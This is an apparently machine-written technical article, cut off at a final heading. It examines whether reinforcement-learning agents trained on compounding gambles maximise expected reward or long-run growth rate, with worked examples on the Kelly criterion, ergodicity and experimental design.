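# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained on risky choices maximise expected reward or long-run growth rate?

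## Expected value, growth rate and what a reinforcement-learning agent learns from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its environment returns a number called the reward that scores the action, and a learning rule shifts the agent towards actions that earn high rewards. In textbooks, the agent's goal is to maximise its expected total reward. The expected value of an outcome is its probability-weighted average, which equals the average over infinitely many parallel runs.

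That average can be a poor predictor of any single run. When gains and losses compound, average wealth across parallel runs may rise without limit while wealth in nearly every individual run shrinks towards zero. The obvious alternative is to maximise the rate at which wealth grows over time in a single run. For some risky choices, the two criteria lead to opposite actions. It is not possible to tell from theory alone which criterion a trained agent's behaviour follows.

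### One coin, two averages

The standard example is a fair coin toss that multiplies a player's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) used it in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* to compare different ways of repeating a gamble. By expected value the game is favourable, because the expected multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, an expected gain of 5% a round. A player who starts with 100 therefore has an expected wealth of 100 × 1.05^T after T rounds.

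Two rounds are enough to show the trouble.

| First toss | Second toss | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 100 → 150 → 225 |
| Heads | Tails | 100 → 150 → 90 |
| Tails | Heads | 100 → 60 → 90 |
| Tails | Tails | 100 → 60 → 36 |

The four endings average 110.25, which is 100 × 1.05², but only one of the four paths ends ahead. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, heads and tails come up in nearly equal numbers, so the typical multiplier per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters explains that wealth averaged over many players grows by 5% a round, while one player's wealth over a long time shrinks by about 5% a round.

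The gap between expected and median wealth widens with more tosses. After 100 tosses, expected wealth is about 13,150 and median wealth is about 0.52. A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. Over 1,000 tosses, a player needs at least 558 heads, and the chance falls to roughly one in 7,000.

Expected value and long-run growth differ in this game because its dynamics are multiplicative, meaning each outcome multiplies current wealth. Under additive dynamics, each outcome adds a fixed amount whatever the current wealth, such as 50 for heads and minus 40 for tails. The expected gain is then 5 a round, and by the law of large numbers a single long run also gains about 5 a round, so maximising expected value also maximises long-run growth.

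For the multiplicative game the law of large numbers still applies, but to logarithms. Wealth after T rounds is the starting wealth times a product of T multipliers; the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the average term of a long sum converges to its expected value. The growth rate g is therefore the expected logarithm of the per-round multiplier m:

g = E(ln m) = ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9 ≈ −0.053

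Undoing the logarithm gives e^g ≈ 0.949, the typical multiplier again. The expected-value criterion averages the multipliers before taking the logarithm, which gives ln 1.05 ≈ +0.049. The average of the logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the gap tends to grow as the multipliers vary more. Here the gap is large enough that g is negative even though the logarithm of the average is positive.

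In physics, a quantity is called ergodic if its average along one long run equals its expected value. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argued that economic theory had assumed this equality without checking it. In the coin game, changes in wealth are not ergodic, because the expected change grows every round while the average change along a single run tends to zero. An ergodicity transformation is a function applied to wealth so that the expected value of its increments equals their average over time. For compounding wealth this function is the logarithm, because changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic. Additive dynamics need no transformation, because the raw changes are already ergodic.

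### How much to stake

A player who may hold some wealth back can do better than all or nothing. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how much better in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). His gambler receives tips over a noisy private wire and places even-money bets on them. Staking everything each time maximises the expected value of the gambler's capital, and it also leaves him broke with probability one if he continues indefinitely. So Kelly maximised the growth rate instead. Write f for the stake (the fraction of current wealth at risk in a round), b for the gain per unit staked, which comes with probability q, and a for the loss per unit staked, which comes with probability p. Then

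g(f) = q ln(1 + bf) + p ln(1 − af), which is largest at f* = q/a − p/b

This f* is the Kelly fraction, provided it lies between 0 and 1. In Kelly's own even-money case, a = b = 1 and the formula reduces to q − p.

For the coin, b is 0.5, a is 0.4 and both probabilities are one half. Setting the derivative of g to zero gives

0.25 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.4f)

Cross-multiplying gives 0.25 − 0.1f = 0.2 + 0.1f, so f = 0.25. A player who stakes a quarter of current wealth faces multipliers of 1.125 and 0.9. The typical multiplier per round is the square root of their product, 1.0125, or about 1.006, so the player's wealth typically grows slowly instead of shrinking. Maximising expected value would instead mean staking everything, because the expected multiplier, 1 + 0.05f, keeps rising up to f = 1.

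| Stake f | Expected multiplier | Typical multiplier | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 1.0125 | 1.006 | 346 | 186 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 1 | 1,181 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1.0375 | 0.981 | about 3,970 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.949 | about 13,150 | 0.52 |

Every stake above one half has a negative growth rate, though each looks better in expectation than the last.

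Kelly wrote that the logarithm appears because it adds up over repeated bets, not because of how the gambler values money. He contrasted this case with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. That gambler should maximise expected value, because his bets follow what this literature began to call additive dynamics half a century later. Kelly also conceded that if the game stops after a known number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs having a fortune against being broke.

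Peters and Gell-Mann (2016) turned this observation into a general method, which first specifies how a gamble repeats and then finds the quantity whose expected value matches its average over time. Peters (2019) brought the argument to a wider audience. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) replied in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, disputing that growth is the right goal. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) brought the coin gamble to machine learning in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, where they gave it to a learning agent. A second line of work, from Brussels, is *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026), which starts from the observation that what counts as optimal depends on the statistical properties of the environment.

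### Agents, policies and returns

In *An ergodicity perspective on reinforcement learning*, Baumann describes the coin game in reinforcement-learning terms. The player is the agent, and each toss is one time step. The state is the player's current wealth, which is the information the agent acts on. The action is the stake, and the reward is the change in wealth after the toss. An episode is a run of tosses from the starting wealth to a stopping point, after which wealth resets to 100 and another episode begins. The policy is the rule the agent learns in training for picking an action in each situation. For example, "always stake a quarter" is a policy, and so is "stake everything when wealth is below 50".

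The return is the total reward over one episode, so in the coin game it is final wealth minus starting wealth. Some papers add the starting wealth back in, which doesn't change the best policy. Many algorithms also multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its full value. One reason for discounting, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, is that a task without an end can have an infinite total reward, and discounting is the usual way to define a return for it.

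Discounting does not solve the coin problem, although it gives less weight to remote, enormous fortunes. A full stake still maximises the expected discounted return at any positive γ, at least over a fixed number of rounds. This is because the expected reward in each round is 0.05f times current wealth, and a higher stake also raises the expected wealth of every later round. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) lists the proper link between discounting and ergodicity as an open research question.

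"Ergodic" also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, which can cause confusion. Researchers usually model an environment as a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. They call the process ergodic when, roughly, the agent can reach every state from every other and its starting state eventually stops mattering. Baumann and colleagues (2023) show that this differs from having ergodic rewards. For example, if an agent never leaves its initial state and earns +1 per step whichever state that is, its rewards are ergodic even though the environment is not.

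Their example in the other direction is wrong, however. An agent moves at random between a state worth +1 and a state worth −1, and they count the rewards as non-ergodic because the variance of the total grows without bound. But the average reward per step converges to zero, which is also its expected value, so the rewards are ergodic. This agrees with a theorem in the 2026 paper by Baumann and colleagues, which shows that rewards that depend only on the transition are ergodic in a finite ergodic chain that starts from its stationary distribution. The theorem doesn't apply to the coin game because rewards there depend on accumulated wealth, which never settles into a stationary distribution.

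### Where the expectation stands

A designer who knew every probability in an agent's environment could calculate the best policy. Reinforcement learning is for cases where some probabilities are unknown. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the algorithm as having to estimate values or policies from sampled experience. Value-based and policy-based methods are the two main families, and the later experiments use both.

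The first family estimates action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy these values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = E( r + γ · max Q*(s′, a′) )

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The expectation applies to the whole right-hand side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the same equation for the value of a state, with the expectation applied to the value of the next state.

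If the reward is final wealth and there is no discounting, the best stake on the coin under the Bellman equation is everything the agent has. With one round left and wealth W, a stake of f has the value W(1 + 0.05f), so the best choice is f = 1 and the state is worth 1.05W. With two rounds left, the agent faces the same problem multiplied by 1.05, so it again stakes everything and the state is worth 1.05²W. The same reasoning applies to any number of rounds. If the reward is instead the logarithm of final wealth, a stake of f in the last round has the value ln W + g(f), and the best stake in every round is 0.25. The Bellman equation can therefore be used to maximise growth, because it maximises the expected value of whatever reward the designer supplies, which by default is plain wealth.

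Q-learning finds the values by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of estimates and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets the size of the correction. In a one-round task the formula simplifies to Q ← Q + α(r − Q), a running average of rewards. If Q starts at 0 and α = 0.1, a reward of 50 moves the estimate to 5, and a reward of −40 then moves it to 0.5. Over many tosses the estimate hovers around the mean reward of 5. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network, which can handle far more states than a table can list.

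Policy-gradient methods dispense with choosing by value and adjust the policy itself. The policy is a neural network with parameters θ that outputs probabilities for the actions, and the objective is the expected return, J(θ) = E(R). Training moves θ a small step in the direction that increases J, a procedure that *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out next to the value-based one. The direction is

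∇J(θ) = E( R · ∇ ln π(θ) )

where π(θ) stands for the probability that the policy gives to the actions taken in an episode. In practice the algorithm plays a batch of episodes, makes the actions of each episode more probable in proportion to its return, and averages over the batch. REINFORCE is the plainest version. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates the return to be expected in each state, so that the policy (the actor) shifts according to how far an outcome beat the estimate. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a popular algorithm of this kind that removes the incentive to move the policy far in a single update.

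A variant called average-reward reinforcement learning maximises reward per step over an endless run. Baumann and colleagues point out that it still takes an expectation before it averages over time, so it differs from the growth criterion despite sounding similar. For the coin, the best choice under this variant is again to stake everything.

### Why the objective leaves the question open

Both families have an expectation in their objective, so in theory a well-trained agent should maximise expected value. In practice, training only approximates that expectation. No algorithm has access to infinitely many parallel runs, so, as Baumann and colleagues note in their 2023 paper, it has to rely on finitely many samples.

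How much this matters depends on the length and number of episodes. In 100-round episodes at full stake, more than half of the expected wealth of 13,150 comes from episodes with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 60,000. A training run of 10,000 episodes will most likely contain none, and its average wealth will then typically be in the low thousands. That is well below the true expectation but still far above the 346 for a quarter stake, so a learner that averaged whole episodes would still prefer the full stake.

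Suppose the learner instead trains on 1,000 episodes of 10,000 rounds each. To finish ahead at full stake, a player needs about 5,575 heads, more than eleven standard deviations above the mean. No realistic training run would contain such an episode. The sample average at full stake is therefore practically zero, although the true expectation is enormous, and the same learner would now prefer a modest stake with no change to its learning rule. Baumann describes a shift of this kind in PPO agents, which learned ruinous stakes from many short episodes and more sensible ones from fewer, longer episodes. An agent can therefore look like a growth-rate maximiser because the episodes that dominate the expected value never occurred in its training.

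The learning rule may also estimate something other than a mean. With a fixed learning rate, Q-learning gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones. A value network trained on squared error moves towards the mean of its targets, whereas one trained on absolute error moves towards their median. In the two-round coin game, the four equally likely endings, 225, 90, 90 and 36, have a mean of 110.25 and a median of 90, and a player who stays out keeps 100. An agent that compares means will therefore play, while one that compares medians will stay out. Staying out also gives the higher growth rate, but the second agent makes that choice without computing a growth rate.

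## Choosing gambles on which the two criteria disagree

An observer can tell an expected-value maximiser from a growth-rate maximiser only when they would choose differently. In the coin game, an expected-value maximiser stakes all its wealth and a growth-rate maximiser stakes a quarter of it. But the coin game's odds are fixed, and an experimenter learns more by varying the odds and recording where the agent's behaviour changes. Published experiments do this either by offering the agent a safe action and a risky one, or by letting it choose how much to stake.

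### A safe action and a risky action

In the simpler design, the agent chooses between two actions in each round. The safe action multiplies its wealth by s. The risky action multiplies its wealth by l with probability p and by w otherwise. Baumann and colleagues (2026) require that l < 1 ≤ s < w, so the risky action can lose money, the safe action never does, and a win on the risky action yields more than the safe action.

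The agent isn't given p and has to learn from outcomes which action is better. The experimenter trains separate agents at different values of p and records how often each one takes the safe action. The risky action always wins at p = 0 and always loses at p = 1, so competent agents must switch from the risky action to the safe one somewhere in between. The indifference point is the loss probability at which agents pick both actions equally often.

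Each criterion predicts a different indifference point. An expected-value maximiser compares s with the expected multiplier of the risky action, and is indifferent when the two are equal:

p·l + (1 − p)·w = s, so p_E = (w − s)/(w − l)

A growth-rate maximiser compares the expected logarithms instead:

p·ln l + (1 − p)·ln w = ln s, so p_T = ln(w/s)/ln(w/l)

The formula for p_E divides the distance from s to w by the distance from l to w, and the formula for p_T does the same with the logarithms of s, w and l.

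p_T is always the smaller of the two. At p = p_E the risky action has an expected multiplier of exactly s. Its typical multiplier is lower than its expected multiplier, so it is below s, and a growth-rate maximiser already prefers to play safe. It must therefore have switched at some lower loss probability.

This divides the loss probabilities into three regions. Below p_T both kinds of agent take the risky action, and above p_E both play safe. Between p_T and p_E, the diagnostic range, an expected-value maximiser takes the risky action while a growth-rate maximiser plays safe. An agent that plays safe above p_E shows that it can avoid a bad bet, but not which criterion it follows.

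Neither formula contains the agent's wealth or the number of repetitions M. Similarly, the best stake in the coin game under either criterion was the same for any number of rounds. If the indifference point of trained agents moves as M grows, as Verbruggen and colleagues report, the cause must lie in the training and not in the expected-value criterion.

Both predictions depend only on the ratios between the multipliers l, s and w, so an experimenter can multiply all three by the same constant to keep wealth within a range that a neural network handles well.

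### Moderate and severe losses

Verbruggen and colleagues set l = 0.5, w = 2 and s = 1.2. The risky action halves or doubles wealth, and the safe action adds 20%. The predictions are

p_E = 0.8/1.5 ≈ 0.533 and p_T = ln(1.667)/ln 4 ≈ 0.368

The diagnostic range is therefore about 0.165 wide. The table compares the risky action with the safe multiplier of 1.2 at four loss probabilities.

| Loss probability p | Expected multiplier of risky action | Typical multiplier of risky action | Expected-value maximiser | Growth-rate maximiser |
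|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.55 | 1.32 | Risky | Risky |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.15 | Risky | Safe |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | Risky | Safe |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 0.87 | Safe | Safe |

The disagreement has large consequences when the choice repeats. With p = 0.45 and a starting wealth of 1, an agent that always plays safe has about 38 after 20 rounds. An agent that always takes the risky action has an expected wealth of about 278 but a median wealth of only 4.

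Many real risks look different from this gamble, because the loss is rare and much larger than the usual gain. A gamble with l = 0.05, w = 1.1 and s = 1.02 has this form. The risky action usually earns 10% where the safe action earns 2%, but it occasionally destroys 95% of the agent's wealth. An agent needs 32 wins in a row to recover from one such loss. The predictions are

p_E = 0.08/1.05 ≈ 0.076 and p_T = ln(1.0784)/ln 22 ≈ 0.024

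An expected-value maximiser thus accepts a loss probability about three times as high as a growth-rate maximiser does. At p = 0.05 the risky action has an expected multiplier of 1.0475, above the safe action's 1.02, but its typical multiplier is about 0.942. Starting from 100, an agent that plays safe for 100 rounds reaches about 724. An agent that takes the risky action every time has an expected wealth of about 10,400 and a median wealth of about 0.27.

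The size of the loss affects this gap more than anything else in the gamble. In the next table, only l varies, with w fixed at 1.1 and s at 1.02.

| Loss multiplier l | p_E | p_T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.533 | 0.515 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.096 |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 0.073 | 0.016 |
| 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.011 |
| 0.000001 | 0.073 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.073 | 0 |

With a loss of only 5%, the diagnostic range is less than two percentage points wide. This gamble has the same p_E as the published one, but it would be nearly useless for telling the two kinds of agent apart. The diagnostic range is narrow whenever the multipliers are nearly equal, because the logarithm is almost a straight line over a short interval.

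As l approaches zero, p_E barely changes, because the agent cannot lose more than everything it has. Lowering l from 0.05 to 0 reduces the expected multiplier by only 0.05p. The logarithm of l, however, falls without limit, so p_T falls to zero. It falls slowly, because halving p_T requires squaring the ratio w/l. To bring p_T from 0.024 down to 0.012, the experimenter would have to lower l from 0.05 to about 0.0023.

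When l = 0, a single loss is permanent, because multiplying zero by any later gain still gives zero. A growth-rate maximiser therefore refuses the risky action if there is any chance of loss, whereas an expected-value maximiser accepts it as long as the loss probability is at most 7.3%.

### Choosing a stake

Verbruggen and colleagues also let agents choose what fraction f of their wealth to stake. A win multiplies the staked wealth by 3, a loss multiplies it by 0.2, and the rest is unchanged. Their p is the probability of winning in this design but of losing in the two-action design, so q stands for the probability of winning here.

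With a gain of 2 and a loss of 0.8 per unit staked, the formula for the Kelly fraction becomes

f* = q/0.8 − (1 − q)/2 = (2.8q − 0.8)/1.6

The stake is 0 if the result is negative and 1 if the result is above 1. The fraction rises linearly from 0 at q ≈ 0.286 to 1 at q ≈ 0.857.

The expected multiplier is 1 + f(2.8q − 0.8), so an expected-value maximiser stakes everything when q is above 0.8/2.8 ≈ 0.286 and nothing when q is below it. Verbruggen and colleagues state this threshold correctly, although a misplaced bracket in an intermediate line of their derivation multiplies the loss term by the wrong probability.

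| Win probability q | Stake of growth-rate maximiser | Stake of expected-value maximiser | Typical multiplier at growth-maximising stake | Typical multiplier at expected-value stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.451 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.107 | 0.775 |
| 0.7 | 0.725 | 1 | 1.443 | 1.331 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2.288 | 2.288 |

Both kinds of agent start betting at the same win probability but differ in how much they bet. The starting point is the same because a very small stake carries almost no compounding penalty, so if a bet is favourable in expectation, some small stake on it also raises the growth rate.

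Suppose an agent facing the same multipliers could stake only everything or nothing. An expected-value maximiser would still start betting at q ≈ 0.286, but a growth-rate maximiser would start only at q ≈ 0.594, where a full stake first has a positive growth rate. The criteria would then disagree over a range of q about 0.31 wide, compared with about 0.57 when the agent can choose any stake.

### What each design can detect

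The two-action design has a clean threshold because an agent gains nothing by mixing the actions across rounds. If an agent takes the risky action in a share φ of its rounds, its growth rate is φ times that of the risky action plus 1 − φ times that of the safe one. This is linear in φ, so the best share is 0 or 1 except at p_T. The share that maximises expected wealth is likewise 0 or 1 except at p_E. An agent that often takes both actions at any other loss probability is therefore still exploring, has not finished learning, or follows neither criterion exactly.

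When an agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake in each round, the growth rate often peaks at a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. One trained agent is therefore much more informative than in the two-action design. At q = 0.5, a stake of 0.7 lies between the two criteria's predictions, and a stake of 0.2 is more cautious than growth maximisation. With only two actions, an agent trained at one loss probability shows only which action it prefers, so the experimenter needs agents at many loss probabilities to see the same distinctions.

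A standard family of utility functions shows how behaviour between and beyond the two criteria would look. A utility function assigns a value to each level of wealth, and an agent then maximises the expected value of that utility. In the isoelastic family, the utility of wealth W is W^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures risk aversion. At η = 0 the agent maximises expected wealth. At η = 1 the formula is replaced by ln W, and the agent maximises growth. For other values of η, the indifference point in the two-action design is

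p_η = (w^(1−η) − s^(1−η))/(w^(1−η) − l^(1−η))

| Risk aversion η | Indifference point, published gamble | Indifference point, severe loss | Stake at q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.533 | 0.076 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.451 | 0.047 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.024 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

An agent with η = 2 chooses the safe action at loss probabilities well below p_T, where both criteria favour the risky one. It is over-cautious by either criterion, but not necessarily irrational. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper on computing Kelly fractions, points out that the Kelly criterion is not optimal for all investors, even in the long run.

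A weakness of the stake design is that stakes cannot go above 1. At q = 0.5, every agent with η below about 0.34 stakes everything, so a full stake does not distinguish an exact expected-value maximiser from a mildly risk-averse agent. The two-action design would give those agents different indifference points. In the stake design, the experimenter can separate them by lowering q, since the Kelly fraction and the stakes of mildly risk-averse agents fall as the odds get worse.

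### Where to place the test probabilities

In experiments on people, the two criteria have disagreed on only a small minority of choices, even after careful selection of the gambles. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, had 18 participants choose between two gambles at a time on two days. Outcomes added to wealth on one day and multiplied it on the other. Each day's nine possible outcomes allowed 6,561 pairs of gambles, which the researchers cut to 144 by requiring that every gamble combine a gain with a loss and that no outcome appear twice in a pair. Participants made 312 choices a day, but linear and logarithmic utility implied different decisions in only 25 of them.

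Those 25 choices provided the most direct evidence. Participants chose the gamble favoured by logarithmic utility 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, when outcomes multiplied their wealth, and 49% on the additive day, when outcomes added to it. The multiplicative result fits growth maximisation. On the additive day, a growth-rate maximiser should have chosen the gamble favoured by linear utility, but participants showed no clear preference.

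Price and Connaughton (2023), in *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, worked out how to choose gambles that better distinguish simulated agents by their risk preferences. Their agents, each with a different risk aversion, chose between a risky payoff and a safe payoff that varied from round to round. The researchers found the safe payoffs at which the least and most risk-averse agents were indifferent between the two options, then chose the narrowest range of safe payoffs that contained both values and was centred on the mean of the risky payoff. With a narrower range, some pairs of agents would never disagree, while a wider one would waste rounds on choices where all agents agree.

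For reinforcement-learning agents, the experimenter varies the loss probability instead of the safe payoff, and should concentrate the tests between p_T and p_E. With a grid in steps of 0.1, only 0.4 and 0.5 fall inside this diagnostic range for the published gamble. These two values are enough to separate a perfect expected-value maximiser from a perfect growth-rate maximiser, but they locate the probability at which an agent switches only to within 0.1, more than half the width of the range.

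In the severe-loss gamble, the same grid has no points in the diagnostic range. Both kinds of agent take the risky action at p = 0 and play safe from p = 0.1 upwards, so their data are identical. A smooth curve fitted to those data could easily have its midpoint near 0.05, halfway between the predictions of 0.024 and 0.076. That would look like evidence of intermediate behaviour but would only reflect the spacing of the grid. More agents or longer training at the same loss probabilities would not distinguish the two kinds of agent.

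Points very close to p_T or p_E are also poor tests, because one of the two kinds of agent is almost indifferent there. In the published gamble at p = 0.52, the expected multiplier of the risky action is 1.22, only 0.02 above that of the safe action, while the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 0.75. An agent would need about 1,400 plays of the risky action to reduce the standard error of its average to 0.02. At p = 0.45 the difference is 0.125, and about 36 plays are enough. An agent that plays safe at p = 0.52 may therefore be an expected-value maximiser that has not seen enough outcomes.

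A reasonable grid for the published gamble would have six points inside the range, from 0.40 to 0.50 in steps of 0.02. For the severe-loss gamble, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 would work. For both gambles, the experimenter should add a few points below p_T to detect over-caution, and a few well above p_E. Verbruggen and colleagues do not list their loss probabilities in the text or parameter tables, so a reader cannot tell from these how many fell between 0.368 and 0.533.

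In the stake design, the two criteria disagree when the win probability q is between about 0.286 and 0.857. The predicted stakes are furthest apart just above 0.286, but the expected gain there is tiny, so an expected-value maximiser would struggle to learn to stake everything. Win probabilities between about 0.4 and 0.7 avoid this problem and still keep the predicted stakes at least 0.275 apart.

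### Controls

Points outside the diagnostic range can still show whether the agent has learned the task. Meder and colleagues included 24 choices in which one gamble was plainly better, and excluded a participant who failed to pick the better one more than half the time. The equivalent for a trained agent is to test it at p = 0 and p = 1. If an agent plays safe when the risky action cannot lose, its indifference point is weak evidence for either criterion.

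A second control replaces multiplication with addition. Suppose the agent starts with 1, the safe action adds 0.2, and the risky action subtracts 0.5 or adds 1. These are the changes in the first round of the published gamble, but they no longer scale with wealth. Expected-value maximisation and growth maximisation both predict a switch at 0.533. An agent that switches near 0.368 in the multiplicative version and near 0.533 in the additive one has adapted to how outcomes accumulate, whereas one that switches near 0.368 in both may simply be risk-averse.

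This control works only while wealth is small compared with the gains and losses. An agent that always maximises the expected logarithm of wealth would switch at 0.368 when its wealth is 1, but at 0.531 when its wealth is 100, because the logarithm is nearly linear over such small relative changes. It would then behave almost exactly like an expected-value maximiser. Price and Connaughton call this effect decision convergence and show that it does not arise in their gambles when the dynamics are fully multiplicative. An additive control should therefore use short episodes and reset wealth to a low level after each one.

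The reward must also be plain wealth in both versions. *KellyBench* (2026), a betting benchmark for language models, instead rewards the change in the logarithm of wealth after each round of matches. As with the logarithmic reward in the coin game, maximising expected reward then also maximises growth, so the two criteria no longer disagree. An agent that learned the Kelly fraction from such a reward could simply be maximising expected reward.

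## When the severe loss is permanent

In the compounding gamble, a possible loss of all wealth separated expected-reward maximisers from growth-rate maximisers well, but that result depends on compounding. If an agent instead earns a fixed reward each round until it is destroyed, an expected-reward maximiser can be almost as cautious as a growth-rate maximiser.

Russian roulette is the usual illustration of a permanent loss. Baumann and colleagues use it in their 2023 paper to show that if many people play one round each, one in six dies, but a single person who plays forever dies with probability one. If each survived round pays a fixed prize, one round is worth five sixths of a prize on average, but a player who never stops wins only five prizes on average in total. The expected value therefore accounts for death if it is calculated over the whole sequence of rounds.

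### A delivery robot

In their 2026 paper, Baumann and colleagues turn the game into a choice between two delivery routes. A robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a delivery nets 90 points, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps and nets 80 points. They point out that the direct route averages more per trip, about 89 points, but that a robot that keeps taking it will almost surely be destroyed.

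This compares one trip with many trips, which is a different matter from comparing expected value with growth. Over many trips, the expected total reward takes into account the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. If a fatal trip earns nothing, the expected total over N direct trips is

90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^N) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^N)

The safe route earns 80N.

| Trips N | Expected total, always direct | Total, always safe | Chance that the robot survives the direct route |
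|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1 | 80 | 99% |
| 10 | 852 | 800 | 90% |
| 22 | 1,767 | 1,760 | 80% |
| 23 | 1,839 | 1,840 | 79% |
| 100 | 5,649 | 8,000 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 8,910 | 80,000 | 0.004% |

If an expected-value maximiser must choose one route for every trip, it also chooses the safe one when there are 23 or more trips. A robot that takes the safe route on all of 100 trips could therefore be maximising either expected reward or long-run growth rate.

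The direct route earns the robot 9.1 extra points now but loses 1% of everything it would earn later, so it is the better choice only when those later earnings would be less than 910 points. A robot that knows how many trips remain can do better than either fixed policy by taking the safe route until 11 trips are left and the direct route from then on. Over 23 trips, this earns about 1,893 points in expectation.

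Discounting has a similar effect to a short horizon. With a discount factor γ per trip and no final trip, the future on the safe route is worth 80γ/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to 910 gives γ = 910/990 ≈ 0.919. An expected-value maximiser takes the direct route below that value and the safe route above it. The threshold is an example of a Blackwell discount factor. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that any policy that is optimal at a discount factor above such a threshold is also optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

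These figures treat all trips as equally long, although a safe trip takes twice as long as a direct one. When the comparison is made over equal time, the safe route overtakes the direct route only after about 1,900 time steps, or 95 safe trips. If the discount factor applies per time step and each trip's points arrive at its end, the threshold rises to about 0.9992.

### How the diagnostic range shrinks

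Suppose now that the experimenter varies the loss probability p. With additive rewards, the growth rate is simply the long-run reward per trip along one run. It is zero on the direct route for any p above zero, because the robot's destruction is then only a matter of time, and 80 on the safe route. So p_T = 0. An expected-value maximiser is indifferent when the immediate gain from the direct route, 10 − 90p, equals p times the value of the future:

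p_E = 10 / (90 + 80γ/(1 − γ))

| Discount factor per trip | Value of the future on the safe route | p_E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.059 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 0.012 |
| 0.99 | 7,920 | 0.00125 |
| 0.999 | 79,920 | 0.000125 |

The two objectives predict different choices only when the loss probability is between zero and p_E, and this range shrinks almost to nothing as the agent becomes more far-sighted. At γ = 0.99, the experimenter would have to test loss probabilities below one in 800, and an agent would need thousands of trips to learn that the danger exists.

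Compounding prevents this. In the earlier gamble, a win multiplies wealth by 1.1, a loss leaves nothing and the safe action multiplies wealth by 1.02. If the probability of loss is 5%, an agent that takes the risky action for 100 rounds has only a 0.6% chance of surviving, but if it survives, its wealth grows almost 13,800-fold. Its expected wealth is about 82 times the starting amount, compared with 7 times for the safe action. The few survivors' gains more than make up for the other agents' losses, however many rounds are played. A surviving robot, by contrast, earns at most 90 points a trip, which cannot make up for hundreds of destroyed robots.

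Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, shows how cautious a pure expected-value maximiser can be. In his main example, the agent's state is a whole number, and the agent enters a permanent catastrophe if that number falls to zero or below. The safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal policy still takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest the catastrophe. Chen's agent is deterred partly by an explicit penalty of 100 points for entering the catastrophe, whereas the delivery robot loses only its future earnings.

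The same objective can also make an agent reckless. When both actions move the agent closer to catastrophe on average, playing safe only delays it. In all 69 such configurations that Chen tested, the optimal policy was to gamble in the states nearest the catastrophe. An agent that generally disliked risk would have no obvious reason to switch from caution to gambling. Tabular Q-learning reproduced both patterns after 500,000 episodes without knowing the transition probabilities.

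Before treating a safe choice as evidence that an agent maximises long-run growth, an experimenter should compute what an expected-reward maximiser would do with the same horizon and discount factor. If it would also play safe, the choice is consistent with both criteria. To keep the loss permanent and still distinguish the criteria, the experimenter should use rewards that compound.

### When training hides the lost future

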